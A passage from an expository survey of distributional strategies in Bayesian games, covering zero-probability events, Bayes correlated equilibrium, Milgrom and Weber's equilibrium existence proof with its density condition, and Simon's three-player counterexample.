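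A behavioural strategy also has six free numbers in this auction, and each matrix corresponds to exactly one such strategy. The strategy does not specify how the randomisations at different values are related. Assuming they are independent works here, but with a continuum of values it leads to a problem much like Aumann's. *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games* (Khan, Rath and colleagues, 2015) explains the problem for a continuum of players who randomise independently. The players' actions can't form a jointly measurable function of the player and the random outcome in the usual sense, so the paper enlarges the family of measurable sets to allow one. A single player in a Bayesian game can avoid this problem by randomising once, after learning the value.

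### Choices at observations of probability zero

With a continuum of values, behavioural strategies also contain surplus detail, because an absurd bid at a single value changes neither the distributional strategy nor the ex-ante payoff. A bidder who otherwise bids half their value could even bid 1 at every rational value without changing the distributional strategy, because the rational numbers are countable and together have probability zero. Every interval of values would then contain absurd bids.

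Conversely, two behavioural strategies that give the same measure must agree except on a set of observations with probability zero. Olszewski and Siegel (2023), in *Equilibrium existence in games with ties*, therefore treat each distributional strategy as an equivalence class of behavioural strategies. All strategies in a class have the same payoffs, so every equilibrium in distributional strategies yields one in behavioural strategies.

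This also determines what equilibrium requires at each observation. Let $r_i(o)$ be the amount by which player $i$'s interim payoff at observation $o$ falls short of the best available there. It is never negative. The most that the player could gain ex ante by changing strategy, the player's utility loss, is its average,

$$\int r_i(o)\,dF_i(o).$$

In equilibrium this average is zero, and a function that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero almost everywhere. So a profile is an equilibrium in distributional strategies exactly when every player plays optimally at almost every observation. (The argument needs a measurable way to pick a best action at each observation. With a finite list of actions, the player can take the first best one on the list.)

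The same average limits how bad an approximate equilibrium can be. If a player's utility loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of an observation at which the player gives up $\delta$ or more is at most $\varepsilon/\delta$. In the small auction, the bidder who played $(0,1,1)$ against $(0,1,2)$ had a utility loss of 1/16 and gave up 1/4 at value 4. The bound is therefore 1/4, which equals the probability of that value.

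In an auction with independent values, suboptimal bids at a set of values with probability zero can be replaced with optimal ones without disturbing the equilibrium. The other players still face the same distribution of bids, so their strategies remain optimal, and the corrected strategies are optimal at every value. When values are continuous and correlated, the conditional distribution of the other bidder's value given a value of exactly 1/2 is arbitrary, because changing the density $f$ at that one value doesn't change the prior. Whether a bid is optimal at exactly 1/2 is therefore undefined until the analyst chooses a version of $f$.

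### When they matter

A distributional strategy can be relied on to determine every player's expected payoff only when the players agree about which events have probability zero. Suppose that in a first-price auction bidder 1 believes their own value is drawn from a uniform distribution, but bidder 2 is certain that it is exactly 1/2. If bidder 1 always bids half their value, bidder 2 expects a bid of 1/4 and, with a value of 0.8, can earn almost 0.55 by bidding slightly more. If bidder 1 instead bids 1 at the value 1/2, but otherwise bids as before, bidder 2 can't make a profit. Bidder 1's distributional strategy is the same in both cases, because a value of exactly 1/2 has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so it doesn't determine bidder 2's payoff.

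One remedy is to change the marginal. In *On Defining Ex Ante Payoffs in Games with Diffuse Prior*, Ambrus and Kolb study games whose unknown state is "uniform" on the whole real line. No such probability distribution exists, so the players' signals have no distribution to serve as the marginal. Ambrus and Kolb instead use an arbitrary reference distribution with a positive density, such as the normal. They argue that all the strategic content is in the conditional distributions over actions, and that the marginal is only a tool for "packaging" these. In the example with the convinced bidder, a reference distribution that puts half its weight on the value 1/2 and spreads the rest uniformly would make the bid at 1/2 part of the measure. Kojevnikov and Song also use a reference distribution in their device for games without a common prior.

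Events of probability zero matter again when players move in turn, because a player can choose to cause one. Suppose bidder 1 bids in public and bidder 2 then replies. If bidder 1 never bids above 1/2 in equilibrium, a measure over the bids that bidder 2 sees and the replies does not determine the reply to a bid of 0.6. Bidder 1 needs to know that reply to judge whether to bid 0.6. This problem did not arise in the earlier cases, where the event was having the value 1/2, which nobody can choose. Ambrus and Kolb extend distributional strategies to a class of multistage games by including the other players' earlier actions among the components of the measure. If the marginal over bids were spread across all possible bids, the measure would determine the reply to almost every bid, but not necessarily to 0.6 itself.

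Sets of probability zero can also mislead an analyst who approximates a continuous game by finite ones. Suppose the uniform values of the continuous auction are replaced by the $k$ equally likely values $1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. Bidding half one's value is then nearly an equilibrium, since no bidder can gain more than $1/(4k)$ by deviating. A rule that bids half the value at those $k$ points and 0 everywhere else is just as good in the finite game, because the other values never occur. Under the uniform distribution, however, this rule bids 0 almost everywhere for every $k$, so the limit of these near-equilibria appears to be "always bid 0", which isn't an equilibrium of the continuous auction because a tiny bid would beat it for certain.

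Gimbert and colleagues use this kind of example to explain why their convergence theorem needs distributional strategies. As measures, the rules put probability $1/k$ on each point $(j/k,\,j/2k)$. These points fill in the line $b=o/2$ as $k$ grows, and the measures converge to the true equilibrium.

### What an outside observer sees

Even with unlimited records of a bidder's values and bids, an observer can learn only the bidder's matrix. The two coin-tossing bidders produce the same records in the long run, as do the bidder who always bids half and the one who bids 1 at rational values. This is the argument for the viewpoint of *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, which emphasizes empirical predictions. The theory does not need to distinguish two strategies that yield the same predictions about everything an observer could see.

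A player can turn a joint distribution into a plan by conditioning on their value. In the matrix above, for example, a bidder with value 4 tosses a fair coin between bidding 1 and 2. With a continuum of values, conditioning gives instructions for almost every value, and the bidder can choose any best action at the rest. This is the usual reply to the objection that a player needs instructions, whereas a joint distribution describes behaviour from outside and includes the frequency of each value, which the player doesn't choose.

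I think the reply succeeds where each player moves once and all share a prior.

Distributional strategies are weakest in the cases of the convinced bidder and the public bid, where conditioning leaves part of the plan open and that part affects someone's decision. Equilibrium existence can also be proved without distributional strategies. *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* extends the theory of weak convergence to behavioural strategies and uses it to improve Milgrom and Weber's existence theorem substantially.

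### Distributions over a population

A joint distribution with a fixed marginal can also describe many players at once, as in Andreu Mas-Colell's *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984). David Schmeidler had studied games with a continuum of players, in which a strategy profile is a measurable function from players to actions. Mas-Colell dropped the players' names and kept only the joint distribution of characteristics and actions. In *Large Distributional Games with Traits*, Khan, Rath and colleagues quote his complaint that a representation of the game fixed in advance is "a sort of straightjacket".

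Carmona (2005), in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell*, gives the definition. A player's characteristic is a payoff function $u(a,\nu)$, which depends on the player's own action $a$ and on the distribution $\nu$ of actions in the population. An equilibrium distribution is a probability measure $\tau$ on pairs $(u,a)$ that meets two conditions:

- its marginal on characteristics is the actual distribution of characteristics in the population;
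- with probability one, the action $a$ in the pair maximises $u(\cdot,\tau_A)$, where $\tau_A$ is the marginal of $\tau$ on actions.

Suppose a continuum of identical commuters choose between two identical bridges, and crossing takes longer the more people use a bridge. In equilibrium, half of them use each bridge. The measure puts 1/2 on each bridge, as does the distributional strategy of a single player who has one possible observation and tosses a coin. The commuters don't need to toss coins, because half of them can always take the north bridge and the other half the south. The measure gives the fraction of players with a characteristic who take each action, but doesn't specify which players do. No commuter can affect the distribution of actions $\tau_A$, whereas one bidder's strategy in an auction affects the other bidder's payoff.

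Here too, a measure may not come from any function. If the players are the points of $[0,1]$ and each has a different characteristic, no measurable function can send half the players in every interval to each bridge. The oscillating bidding strategies had no limit for the same reason. Carmona shows that equilibrium functions and equilibrium distributions produce the same distributions of actions whenever there are countably many actions or countably many characteristics. When both are uncountable, some games have an equilibrium distribution but no equilibrium function.

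### Actions correlated beyond the observations

Players using distributional strategies randomise independently once they have their observations, whereas in a correlated strategy profile their actions may depend on a shared random device.

A Bayes correlated equilibrium goes further and uses one joint distribution for the actions of all players and the unknown state of the world. Suppose two firms each decide whether to enter a market. Demand is high or low with equal probability, and neither firm observes it. When demand is high, a firm that enters alone earns 3, and two entrants lose 1 each. When demand is low, any entrant loses 1. Staying out earns 0. Now imagine a mediator who knows the demand and privately advises each firm, with these probabilities:

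| | only firm 1 enters | only firm 2 enters | both enter | neither enters | row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **high demand** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **low demand** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A firm advised to enter can infer that demand is high and that it will be alone, so it expects to earn 3 by entering. A firm advised to stay out would lose 1 by entering, either because demand is low or because the other firm is entering. Both firms therefore do best to follow the advice, and each earns 0.75 on average.

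If the firms observe nothing, no pair of distributional strategies can do this, because each firm's strategy is just a probability of entering, which can't vary with demand. A firm that enters alone earns 1 on average, and each firm loses 1 if both enter, so together they can earn at most 1, compared with 1.5 under the mediator. If each firm entered independently with probability 1/4, which is how often the mediator advises it to enter, both would enter 1/16 of the time.

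Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, define Bayes correlated equilibrium by two conditions. The first is obedience: a player who knows only the recommended action has no reason to choose another. The second fixes the marginal distribution of the state, so the row totals in the table must equal the prior probabilities of high and low demand. Neither condition involves the players' observations.

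Bergemann and Morris acknowledge that a mediator who knows what no player knows may seem contrived. They justify the mediator with a theorem that the Bayes correlated equilibria of a game are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium under some information structure, meaning some specification of what the players observe. In the example, we can treat the mediator's advice as each firm's observation. Each firm's distributional strategy then puts probability 1/4 on being advised to enter and entering, and 3/4 on being advised to stay out and staying out. These strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The correlation is now in the prior over observations, and the payoff formula accounts for it by weighting the pairs in which exactly one firm is advised to enter by 4/3, the pair in which neither is by 8/9, and the pair in which both are by 0.

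The concept suits an observer who sees actions and outcomes but not what the players knew. Bergemann and Morris point out that such information is in people's minds and generally very hard to observe. In their model, which has a continuum of players, quadratic payoffs and normally distributed uncertainty, two correlations describe every equilibrium, one between a player's action and the state and the other between the actions of any two players. An observer who assumes nothing about the players' information can use data on actions and states to infer the signs of some payoff parameters, but not whether a player wants to do more or less of something when the others do more of it.

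## The proof that an equilibrium exists

Distributional strategies form a convex set, and each player's expected payoff is linear in their own strategy. For a fixed-point argument, the set of strategies must also be compact and the payoffs continuous. Milgrom and Weber found conditions that ensure both.

### The theorem and its conditions

The first theorem in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* concerns Bayesian games with finitely many players and bounded payoffs. It makes four assumptions:

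- each player's observations form a complete separable metric space;
- each player's actions form a compact metric space;
- payoffs are equicontinuous in actions;
- information is absolutely continuous.

Under these assumptions the game has an equilibrium in distributional strategies.

The assumption that observations lie in a complete, separable metric space is mild. A space is complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space, and separable if some countable subset comes arbitrarily close to every point. The real line meets both conditions, as does any finite or countable set.

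Equicontinuity is stronger than continuity. A payoff is continuous in actions if, for any given observations, small enough changes in the actions change it only slightly. How small the changes must be may depend on the observations. Under equicontinuity, one size of change works for all observations. Milgrom and Weber require this only outside a set of observations whose probability can be as small as we like. Any game with finitely many actions meets this condition, as Gimbert and colleagues note for their school-choice game, because an action cannot change by less than the smallest distance between two actions. Uniformly continuous payoffs also meet it, and *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) cites the theorem for payoffs of that kind.

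Information is absolutely continuous if every event that would have probability zero under independent draws from the players' marginals also has probability zero under the prior. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, this is equivalent to the existence of the density $f$ that weights each combination of observations in the payoff formula. We call this the density condition.

Einy and Haimanko (2019), in *Equilibrium Existence in Games With a Concave Bayesian Potential*, reduce the assumptions that matter to two, the continuity of payoffs in actions and the density condition. Neither requires payoffs to be continuous in the observations, so a payoff may jump when an observation crosses a threshold, as it does in Gimbert and colleagues' game when a student's score passes a rival's.

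A variant of the small auction shows what the theorem covers. Let two bidders have independent values, uniform on $[0,4]$, and let the legal bids again be 0, 1 and 2, with ties split evenly. Nash's theorem does not apply, because the values form a continuum, but all four assumptions hold. There must be an equilibrium, and in this case we can find one. Suppose the opponent bids 0 with a value below 4/3 and 1 otherwise, so that the two bids have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Bids of 0, 1 and 2 then win with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1, and a bidder with value $o$ expects

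$$\frac{o}{6},\qquad \frac{2(o-1)}{3},\qquad o-2.$$

Bidding 1 beats bidding 0 when $o$ is above 4/3, and bidding 2 beats bidding 1 only when $o$ is above 4, which never happens, so the strategy is a best response to itself. If the values were correlated through a complicated joint density, a guess like this might fail, but the theorem would still guarantee an equilibrium.

### Weak convergence and compactness

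Weber recalls that in the autumn of 1979 he brought the definition of a distributional strategy to Milgrom's office, and that Milgrom outlined an existence proof on the spot. The prior distribution of a player's observation is tight, so if the set of actions is compact, the whole set of distributional strategies is tight, and by Prohorov's theorem it is compact. Glicksberg's theorem should then show that an equilibrium exists. Weber had to ask him for explanations several times, and admits that he had not memorised Patrick Billingsley's textbook *Convergence of Probability Measures*, as Milgrom evidently had.

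The outline relies on a particular notion of a limit. A sequence of probability measures $\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\dots$ converges weakly to $\sigma$ if

$$\int c\,d\sigma^k\;\to\;\int c\,d\sigma\quad\text{for every bounded continuous function } c.$$

If a bidder always bids $1/k$, then as $k$ grows the measures converge weakly to the measure of a bidder who always bids 0, because a continuous function of the bid tends to its value at 0. The probability of bidding exactly 0 is zero for every $k$ but one under the limit measure. Weak convergence allows this because the function that equals 1 at a bid of 0 and 0 at every other bid is not continuous. In an auction with a continuum of bids, payoffs are likewise discontinuous at tied bids, so the theorem does not cover such auctions.

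A sequence of probability measures can fail to have a weak limit because its probability moves off to infinity. For example, the sequence whose $k$th measure puts all its probability on the number $k$ has no weak limit. Tightness rules this out. A set of measures is tight if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, some compact set has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under every measure in the set. By Prohorov's theorem, every sequence in a tight set of measures on a separable metric space has a weakly convergent subsequence.

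Any single probability measure on a complete separable metric space is tight. Countably many balls of radius 1 cover the space, so finitely many of them contain all but $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability. Finitely many balls of radius 1/2 contain all but $\varepsilon/4$, and so on for ever smaller radii. The set of points that lie in the chosen balls at every stage has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Finitely many balls of any given radius cover this set, so its closure is compact because the space is complete.

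The marginal condition extends tightness from one measure to all of a player's strategies. Choose a compact set $K$ of observations with $F_i(K)\ge 1-\varepsilon$. The set $K\times A_i$ is compact because the actions are, and for every distributional strategy

$$\sigma_i(K\times A_i)=F_i(K)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a bidder's estimate of an object's value has a standard normal distribution and bids must lie in $[0,10]$. The estimate falls between −2.58 and 2.58 with probability 0.99, so the rectangle of estimates in that range and bids in $[0,10]$ has probability 0.99 under every strategy. Without the marginal condition, the bidder could put all the probability on an estimate of 100, or 1,000, and no bounded rectangle would hold most of the probability for every strategy.

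We must still check that the limit from Prohorov's theorem is a strategy. Let $h$ be a bounded continuous function of the observation alone. Every strategy in the sequence has marginal $F_i$, so the average of $h$ is $\int h\,dF_i$ under each of them, and therefore also under the limit. Averages of bounded continuous functions determine a probability measure, so the limit has marginal $F_i$ too. The set of player $i$'s distributional strategies is therefore compact.

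The assumption that action sets are compact cannot be dropped. If two players each name a number and the higher number wins a prize, the strategies "name $k$" have no limit as $k$ grows, and the game has no equilibrium. Against any strategy, a player can win with probability as close to 1 as they like by naming a large enough number, so in an equilibrium both players would have to win with probability 1, which is impossible.

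### Why payoffs are continuous

Milgrom's outline, as Weber remembers it, leaves out the continuity of payoffs, and this is where the density does its work. The payoff to player $i$ is

$$U_i(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)=\int w_i(o,a)\,d\sigma_1(o_1,a_1)\cdots d\sigma_n(o_n,a_n),\qquad w_i(o,a)=u_i(a;o)\,f(o).$$

He, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games*, call $w_i$ the density-weighted payoff. It need not be a bounded continuous function of all its arguments, because $f$ can be unbounded and both $f$ and $u_i$ can jump as the observations change. If it were, the continuity of expected payoffs would follow almost at once from the definition of weak convergence. The proof therefore replaces $w_i$ with a better-behaved function and shows that this changes expected payoffs only slightly, with a single bound that holds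 for every strategy profile.

Let $M$ be a bound on the size of $u_i$, and let $\mu$ be the product of the marginals $F_1,\dots,F_n$, the distribution the observations would have if they were independent.

1. Reduce the actions to a finite list. Equicontinuity provides a distance $\delta$ such that moving every action by less than $\delta$ changes $u_i$ by at most $\varepsilon$, except on observations with total probability at most $\varepsilon$. Because the action sets are compact, each player has a finite list of actions that comes within $\delta$ of every action. Replace the payoff at any action by a weighted average of the payoffs at nearby actions on the list, with weights that vary continuously. If the list of bids is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, this is linear interpolation, and a bid of 0.37 puts weight 0.3 on the bid 0.3 and weight 0.7 on the bid 0.4. The average error under the prior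 is at most $\varepsilon+2M\varepsilon$.

2. Smooth out the observations. For each combination of actions on the lists, $w_i$ is now a function of the observations only. Its average size under $\mu$ is at most $M$, because the average of $f$ under $\mu$ is 1. Any function with a finite average size can be approximated in average, as closely as we like, by a finite sum of products $h_1(o_1)\cdots h_n(o_n)$ of bounded continuous functions.

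3. Compare payoffs. The first two steps produce a function $g(o,a)$, a finite sum of products in which each factor is a bounded continuous function of one player's observation and action. Let $e(o)$ be the largest gap between $w_i(o,a)$ and $g(o,a)$ over all actions. Every strategy profile gives the observations the distribution $\mu$, because every strategy satisfies the marginal condition. So for every profile,

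$$\Big|\,U_i(\sigma)-\int g\,d\sigma_1\cdots d\sigma_n\Big|\;\le\;\int e(o)\,d\mu(o),$$

and the right-hand side is as small as we please and does not depend on the strategies.

4. Take limits. Since each $\sigma_j$ enters separately, the average of $g$ is a sum of products of averages, one factor for each player. If every player's strategies converge weakly, each factor converges by definition, so the average of $g$ converges. The limit of the payoffs can then differ from the payoff at the limit by at most twice the error in step 3. That error was arbitrary, so the difference is zero.

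Step 3 would fail if the marginals could change. Suppose a payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the observation, uniform on $[0,1]$, reaches 1/2, and a straight ramp between 0.49 and 0.5 replaces the jump. The average error is the area of a triangle, 0.005, whatever the player does. If the player could choose the distribution of their own observation, they could put all of it just below 1/2 and make the average error nearly 1.

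The first two steps use the density to turn averages under the prior into averages under $\mu$. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, compare the density condition with an assumption that Hans Witsenhausen used in 1988 to turn a dynamic model of distributed control into a static one.

### The fixed point

Nash's argument can use Kakutani's theorem, which applies to sets in finite-dimensional space. That theorem is enough for the small auction, where a strategy is a matrix of nine numbers. With a continuum of values, a strategy has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so Kakutani's theorem no longer applies. Irving Glicksberg extended it in 1952 to infinite-dimensional spaces that satisfy a technical condition, and the space of measures under weak convergence satisfies it. Let $S$ be a nonempty, compact, convex set in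 such a space, and let $B$ assign to each point of $S$ a nonempty convex subset of $S$. Suppose also that whenever $x^k\to x$, $y^k\to y$ and each $y^k$ lies in $B(x^k)$, the limit $y$ lies in $B(x)$. Then, by Glicksberg's theorem, some point $x$ belongs to $B(x)$.

Here $S$ is the set of strategy profiles, and $B(\sigma)$ contains the profiles in which each player plays a best response to $\sigma$. We can check the requirements in turn:

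- $S$ is nonempty, because a player can always choose the same action at every observation. We have already seen that it is convex and compact.
- A best response exists, because a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum.
- The set of best responses is convex, because payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy.
- Best responses survive limits. Suppose $\tau_i^k$ is a best response to $\sigma_{-i}^k$ for every $k$. Then for any other strategy $\rho_i$,

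$$U_i(\tau_i^k,\sigma_{-i}^k)\ge U_i(\rho_i,\sigma_{-i}^k).$$

Both sides of the inequality converge, so it holds in the limit, and the limit of the $\tau_i^k$ is therefore a best response to the limit of the $\sigma_{-i}^k$.

Glicksberg's theorem then gives a profile that is a best response to itself, which is an equilibrium.

When the players are interchangeable, as students are in Gimbert and colleagues' game, a small change to the proof gives a symmetric equilibrium. We start from one strategy $\sigma$ instead of a whole profile, and consider one player's best responses when all the others play $\sigma$. The same argument gives a fixed point, which is a strategy that everyone can play in equilibrium.

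The theorem gives no method for finding an equilibrium, and a game may have many. In one of Gimbert and colleagues' examples, two students compete for two schools with one place each, and each student may apply to only one school. Each school tends to prefer the student who likes it less, and the game has infinitely many symmetric equilibria.

The same proof works for strategies that are not responses to private information. In *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (2025), where agents compete through what they disclose, an agent's strategy is a joint distribution with a fixed marginal on the agent's value. The original payoffs have jumps, so the paper adds noise and proves that the new payoffs are continuous. It uses the portmanteau theorem, which shows that under weak convergence the expectation of a bounded function with jumps still converges if the limit measure gives the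 jump points probability zero. Glicksberg's theorem then gives an equilibrium.

### Two players who try to match

Suppose there is no density because two players observe the same number, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose both choose the $n$-th binary digit of the number they observe. This is the oscillating strategy of the earlier auction example, with actions 0 and 1 in alternate strips of width $2^{-n}$. As $n$ grows, each player's distributional strategy converges weakly to a fair coin toss that ignores the observation.

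If the two players observe the same number, they always choose the same digit, so the payoff is 1 for every $n$. In the limit each player tosses their own coin and they match half the time, so the payoff drops to 1/2 and is not continuous. If instead the two observations are independent, the digits match half the time, and the payoff is 1/2 for every $n$ and in the limit. The measures that describe the players' strategies are the same in both games, which differ only in the prior.

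Strong correlation alone does not cause the trouble, as an intermediate case shows. Let the two observations have the same first ten binary digits and independent digits after that. They never differ by more than 1/1024, but the prior has a density, which equals 1,024 on 1,024 small squares along the diagonal of the unit square and 0 elsewhere.

| what both players do | same observation | first ten digits the same | independent observations |
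|---|---|---|---|
| play the $n$-th digit, $n\le 10$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| play the $n$-th digit, $n>10$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| toss separate coins (the limit) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the middle column the players can coordinate on coarse features of their observations but not on arbitrarily fine ones. Once the strips are narrow enough, the payoff falls to its limiting value. Sharing $m$ digits gives a density of $2^m$, and continuity holds however large $m$ is. It fails only when the players share every digit, and the prior then lies entirely on the diagonal and has no density. *Locally Finite Knowledge Structures* (2011) makes the same observation about any two players who always share identical atomless information.

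The proof fails at step 2 because functions that are close on average under the product of the marginals need not be close on the diagonal, where all the observations fall.

Greinecker and colleagues point to an example in Milgrom and Weber's own paper as the simplest case of this effect, which Roger Myerson and Philip Reny call strategic entanglement. Correlation survives in the limit although the device that produced it has disappeared. The effect is also typical. Hellman and Levy report a result of Maxwell Stinchcombe's for a class of games in which players share some continuously distributed information. In these games, expected payoffs are not continuous in strategies for all but exceptional payoff functions.

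A stricter notion of convergence, under which strategies are close only if they prescribe nearly the same actions at nearly all observations, makes payoffs continuous even when players share an observation. But the strategy set is then no longer compact, because the binary-digit strategies, like the oscillating bids, have no convergent subsequence. Einy and Haimanko describe this as a tension between continuity and compactness. Under the density condition, weak convergence gives both.

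The matching game still has an equilibrium, in which both players always choose 0. The proof fails when the payoff is discontinuous, but an equilibrium may still exist. Some games without a density, however, have no equilibrium.

### Which models have a density

Einy and Haimanko list the standard cases that satisfy the density condition. The condition holds when observations are independent, and the argument for finitely many possible observations also works for countably many.

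With countably many types, a density exists even under perfect correlation. Suppose the two bidders in the small auction always have the same value, which is 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The density is 4 where both values are 0, 2 where both are 2, 4 where both are 4, and zero elsewhere. With $k$ equally likely shared values, the density would be $k$ on the diagonal. It grows without limit as $k$ increases and the values approach a continuum, just as it did with shared binary digits.

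The condition also holds whenever the observations have a joint density $p(o_1,o_2)$ in the usual sense. Then $f$ is $p$ divided by the product of the two marginal densities. For two normally distributed signals with correlation 0.9, $f$ is about 15 at the point where both signals are two standard deviations above the mean, and it is unbounded further out. The proof still works because it only uses the fact that $f$ has a finite average.

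Calculating $f$ is rarely necessary. Kojevnikov and Song prove that if the prior is absolutely continuous relative to some product of distributions, one for each player, it is absolutely continuous relative to the product of its own marginals. For example, suppose several oil companies each estimate the oil under a tract, and their estimates equal the true amount plus independent normal errors. Whatever the distribution of the true amount, an event with zero volume in the space of estimates has probability zero, so the condition holds. The result also covers priors formed by conditioning independent draws on an event with positive probability. Gimbert and colleagues' students are an example, since drawing types without replacement is the same as drawing them independently and keeping only the draws in which all the types differ.

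He and colleagues point out that the condition does not restrict how the parts of one player's own observation relate to each other. For example, a company can hold a survey and an exact copy of it. But the condition fails if companies have private surveys and also see one continuously distributed public signal. Kojevnikov and Song give this as an example where their extension of the condition to players without a common prior also fails.

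In applied work, checking the theorem's assumptions may take only a few lines. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) studies two senders who each hold a private pool of evidence and choose which items to disclose. Each sender's observations form a compact metric space, and there are finitely many sets of items to disclose. Payoffs are bounded, and the two pools are independent given the commonly known state. The theorem therefore gives an equilibrium in distributional strategies, and conditioning on the observations turns it into one in behavioural strategies.

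### Balder's version

Neither equicontinuity nor the density condition involves a distance between observations. The proof uses one only for weak convergence, whose test functions are continuous in the observation. In 1988 Erik Balder removed the need for a distance in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, which states the existence theorem for behavioural strategies.

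Balder's approach defines convergence for the strategies themselves. Behavioural strategies $\beta^k$ of player $i$ converge to $\beta$ if

$$\int h(o)\Big[\int c(a)\,\beta^k(da\,|\,o)\Big]dF_i(o)\;\to\;\int h(o)\Big[\int c(a)\,\beta(da\,|\,o)\Big]dF_i(o)$$

for every continuous function $c$ of the action and every function $h$ of the observation with a finite average size. Since $h$ need not be continuous, the observations need no distance. Greinecker and colleagues identify the machinery as that of Young measures, which assign a probability distribution to each point. Mathematicians had already used these in the calculus of variations to describe limits of rapidly oscillating functions.

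With finitely many actions, the proof of compactness does not need Prohorov's theorem. A behavioural strategy is a list of functions $p(o,a)$, one for each action, with values between 0 and 1. By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, the set of such lists is compact under this kind of convergence. Limits of strategies are still strategies, because the probabilities remain nonnegative and add up to 1.

When the observations form a complete separable metric space, this convergence agrees with weak convergence of the corresponding distributional strategies because, as in step 3 above, we can replace any $h$ by a bounded continuous function that is close to it on average under $F_i$. The resulting error is equally small for every strategy, since every strategy has the same marginal $F_i$ on observations.

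Balder's theorem also requires only that payoffs be continuous in actions at each combination of observations, not that they be equicontinuous. For example, the payoff $\cos(a/o)$, with the action $a$ in $[0,1]$ and the observation $o$ uniform on $(0,1]$, is continuous in $a$ for each $o$. For small $o$, however, changing $a$ by only $\pi o$ can take the payoff from 1 to −1, so no single limit on the change in $a$ keeps the change in payoff small for every observation. If we ignore observations below 0.01, which have probability 0.01, then changing the action by less than 0.0001 changes the payoff by less than 0.01.

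The same thing happens in general. For each combination of observations, the payoff is continuous on a compact set of actions, so it changes by at most $\varepsilon$ when actions move by less than some distance. As we shrink the distance, the probability of the observations for which it is still too large tends to zero. So we can choose a single distance that works for all observations outside a set of arbitrarily small probability, and step 1 of the continuity proof used only this.

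Balder kept the density condition. The binary-digit strategies converge to the coin toss in this sense too, so two players who observe the same number would still match every time along the sequence but only half the time in the limit.

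## Shared signals and games in several stages

The matching game has an equilibrium even though its prior has no density. Jacobovic and Solan credit Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White with proving that an equilibrium always exists when all players have the same information. For each value of the shared signal, the players face an ordinary game and can play one of its equilibria. An equilibrium may not exist when the players' observations overlap but are not identical, so that a player reasoning about the others has to consider infinitely many further observations.

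### Simon's three players

Robert Simon gave the first example in *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria* (2003). Chance tosses a fair coin for every integer position and writes down $a$ or $b$, producing a sequence $x$ that is infinite in both directions. Player 1 learns $x$ except for its orientation around position 0, so Player 1 cannot tell $x$ from the sequence with positions $i$ and $-i$ swapped for every $i$. Players 2 and 3 cannot tell $x$ from the sequence with positions $i$ and $1-i$ swapped for every $i$. Each player considers the two possible sequences equally likely.

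Applying one reflection and then the other shifts the sequence by one place. To predict player 2, player 1 must consider two sequences. Player 2's behaviour at each depends on what player 1 would do at another sequence, and so on through all the shifts of $x$ and their mirror images. Simon calls this countable set a cell. The prior has no density, because player 1's observation narrows player 2's observation to two possibilities, each of which had probability zero beforehand.

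All three players choose $L$ or $R$. Players 2 and 3 each earn 1 for matching player 1 and −1 for failing to. Player 2 earns 1 more for matching on $L$ if player 3 also plays $L$, and player 3 earns 1 more for matching on $R$ if player 2 also plays $R$. Player 1 wants to mismatch, and the payoffs depend on the letter at position 0, which player 1 always knows:

| players 2 and 3 play | player 1 plays $L$ | player 1 plays $R$ |
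|---|---|---|
| $L$ and $L$ | −1 | 1 |
| $R$ and $R$ | 1 | −1 |
| $L$ and $R$ | 1 if the letter is $a$, else 0 | 1 if the letter is $b$, else 0 |
| $R$ and $L$ | 0 | 0 |

The proof that no measurable equilibrium exists has four steps.

1. The bonuses ensure that, in equilibrium, player 2 plays $L$ for certain or player 3 plays $R$ for certain. A single number $z$ can therefore describe the behaviour of both. It is 0 when both do so, and it tends to $+\infty$ as the pair approaches $(L,L)$ and to $-\infty$ as it approaches $(R,R)$.

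2. Suppose player 1 randomises, and so must be indifferent. Simon scales $z$ so that its values at player 1's two candidate sequences must then add up to 1 if the letter is $a$ and to −1 if it is $b$. For example, suppose the letter is $a$ and $z=0$ at one candidate. At the other, player 2 must play $L$ and player 3 must play $L$ with probability 2/3. Player 1 then expects $\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac13\big)=\tfrac13$ from $L$ and $\tfrac12\big(0+\tfrac23\big)=\tfrac13$ from $R$.

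3. Players 2 and 3 act alike at their own two candidates, so the same rule links $z$ at $x$ to $z$ at the shifted sequence. Over two shifts, $z$ changes by 2, −2 or 0, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. It performs a random walk. If $z$ were measurable, it would stay below some bound $M$ in size with probability 9/10. Shifting does not change probabilities, so by the ergodic theorem $z$ would stay below $M$ for nine tenths of the shifts of almost every sequence. But a random walk spends a vanishing share of its time in any bounded range.

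4. In the remaining cells, somebody's behaviour alternates between $L$ and $R$ from one shift to the next, unless the cell contains one or two exceptional points. Cells with exceptional points have total probability zero, since a cell is infinite and shifts preserve probability. Alternation is also impossible. Two shifts would leave the set where, say, player 1 plays $L$ unchanged, and for coin tosses such a set has probability 0 or 1 if it is measurable. One shift would turn it into the set where player 1 plays $R$, so both would have the same probability.

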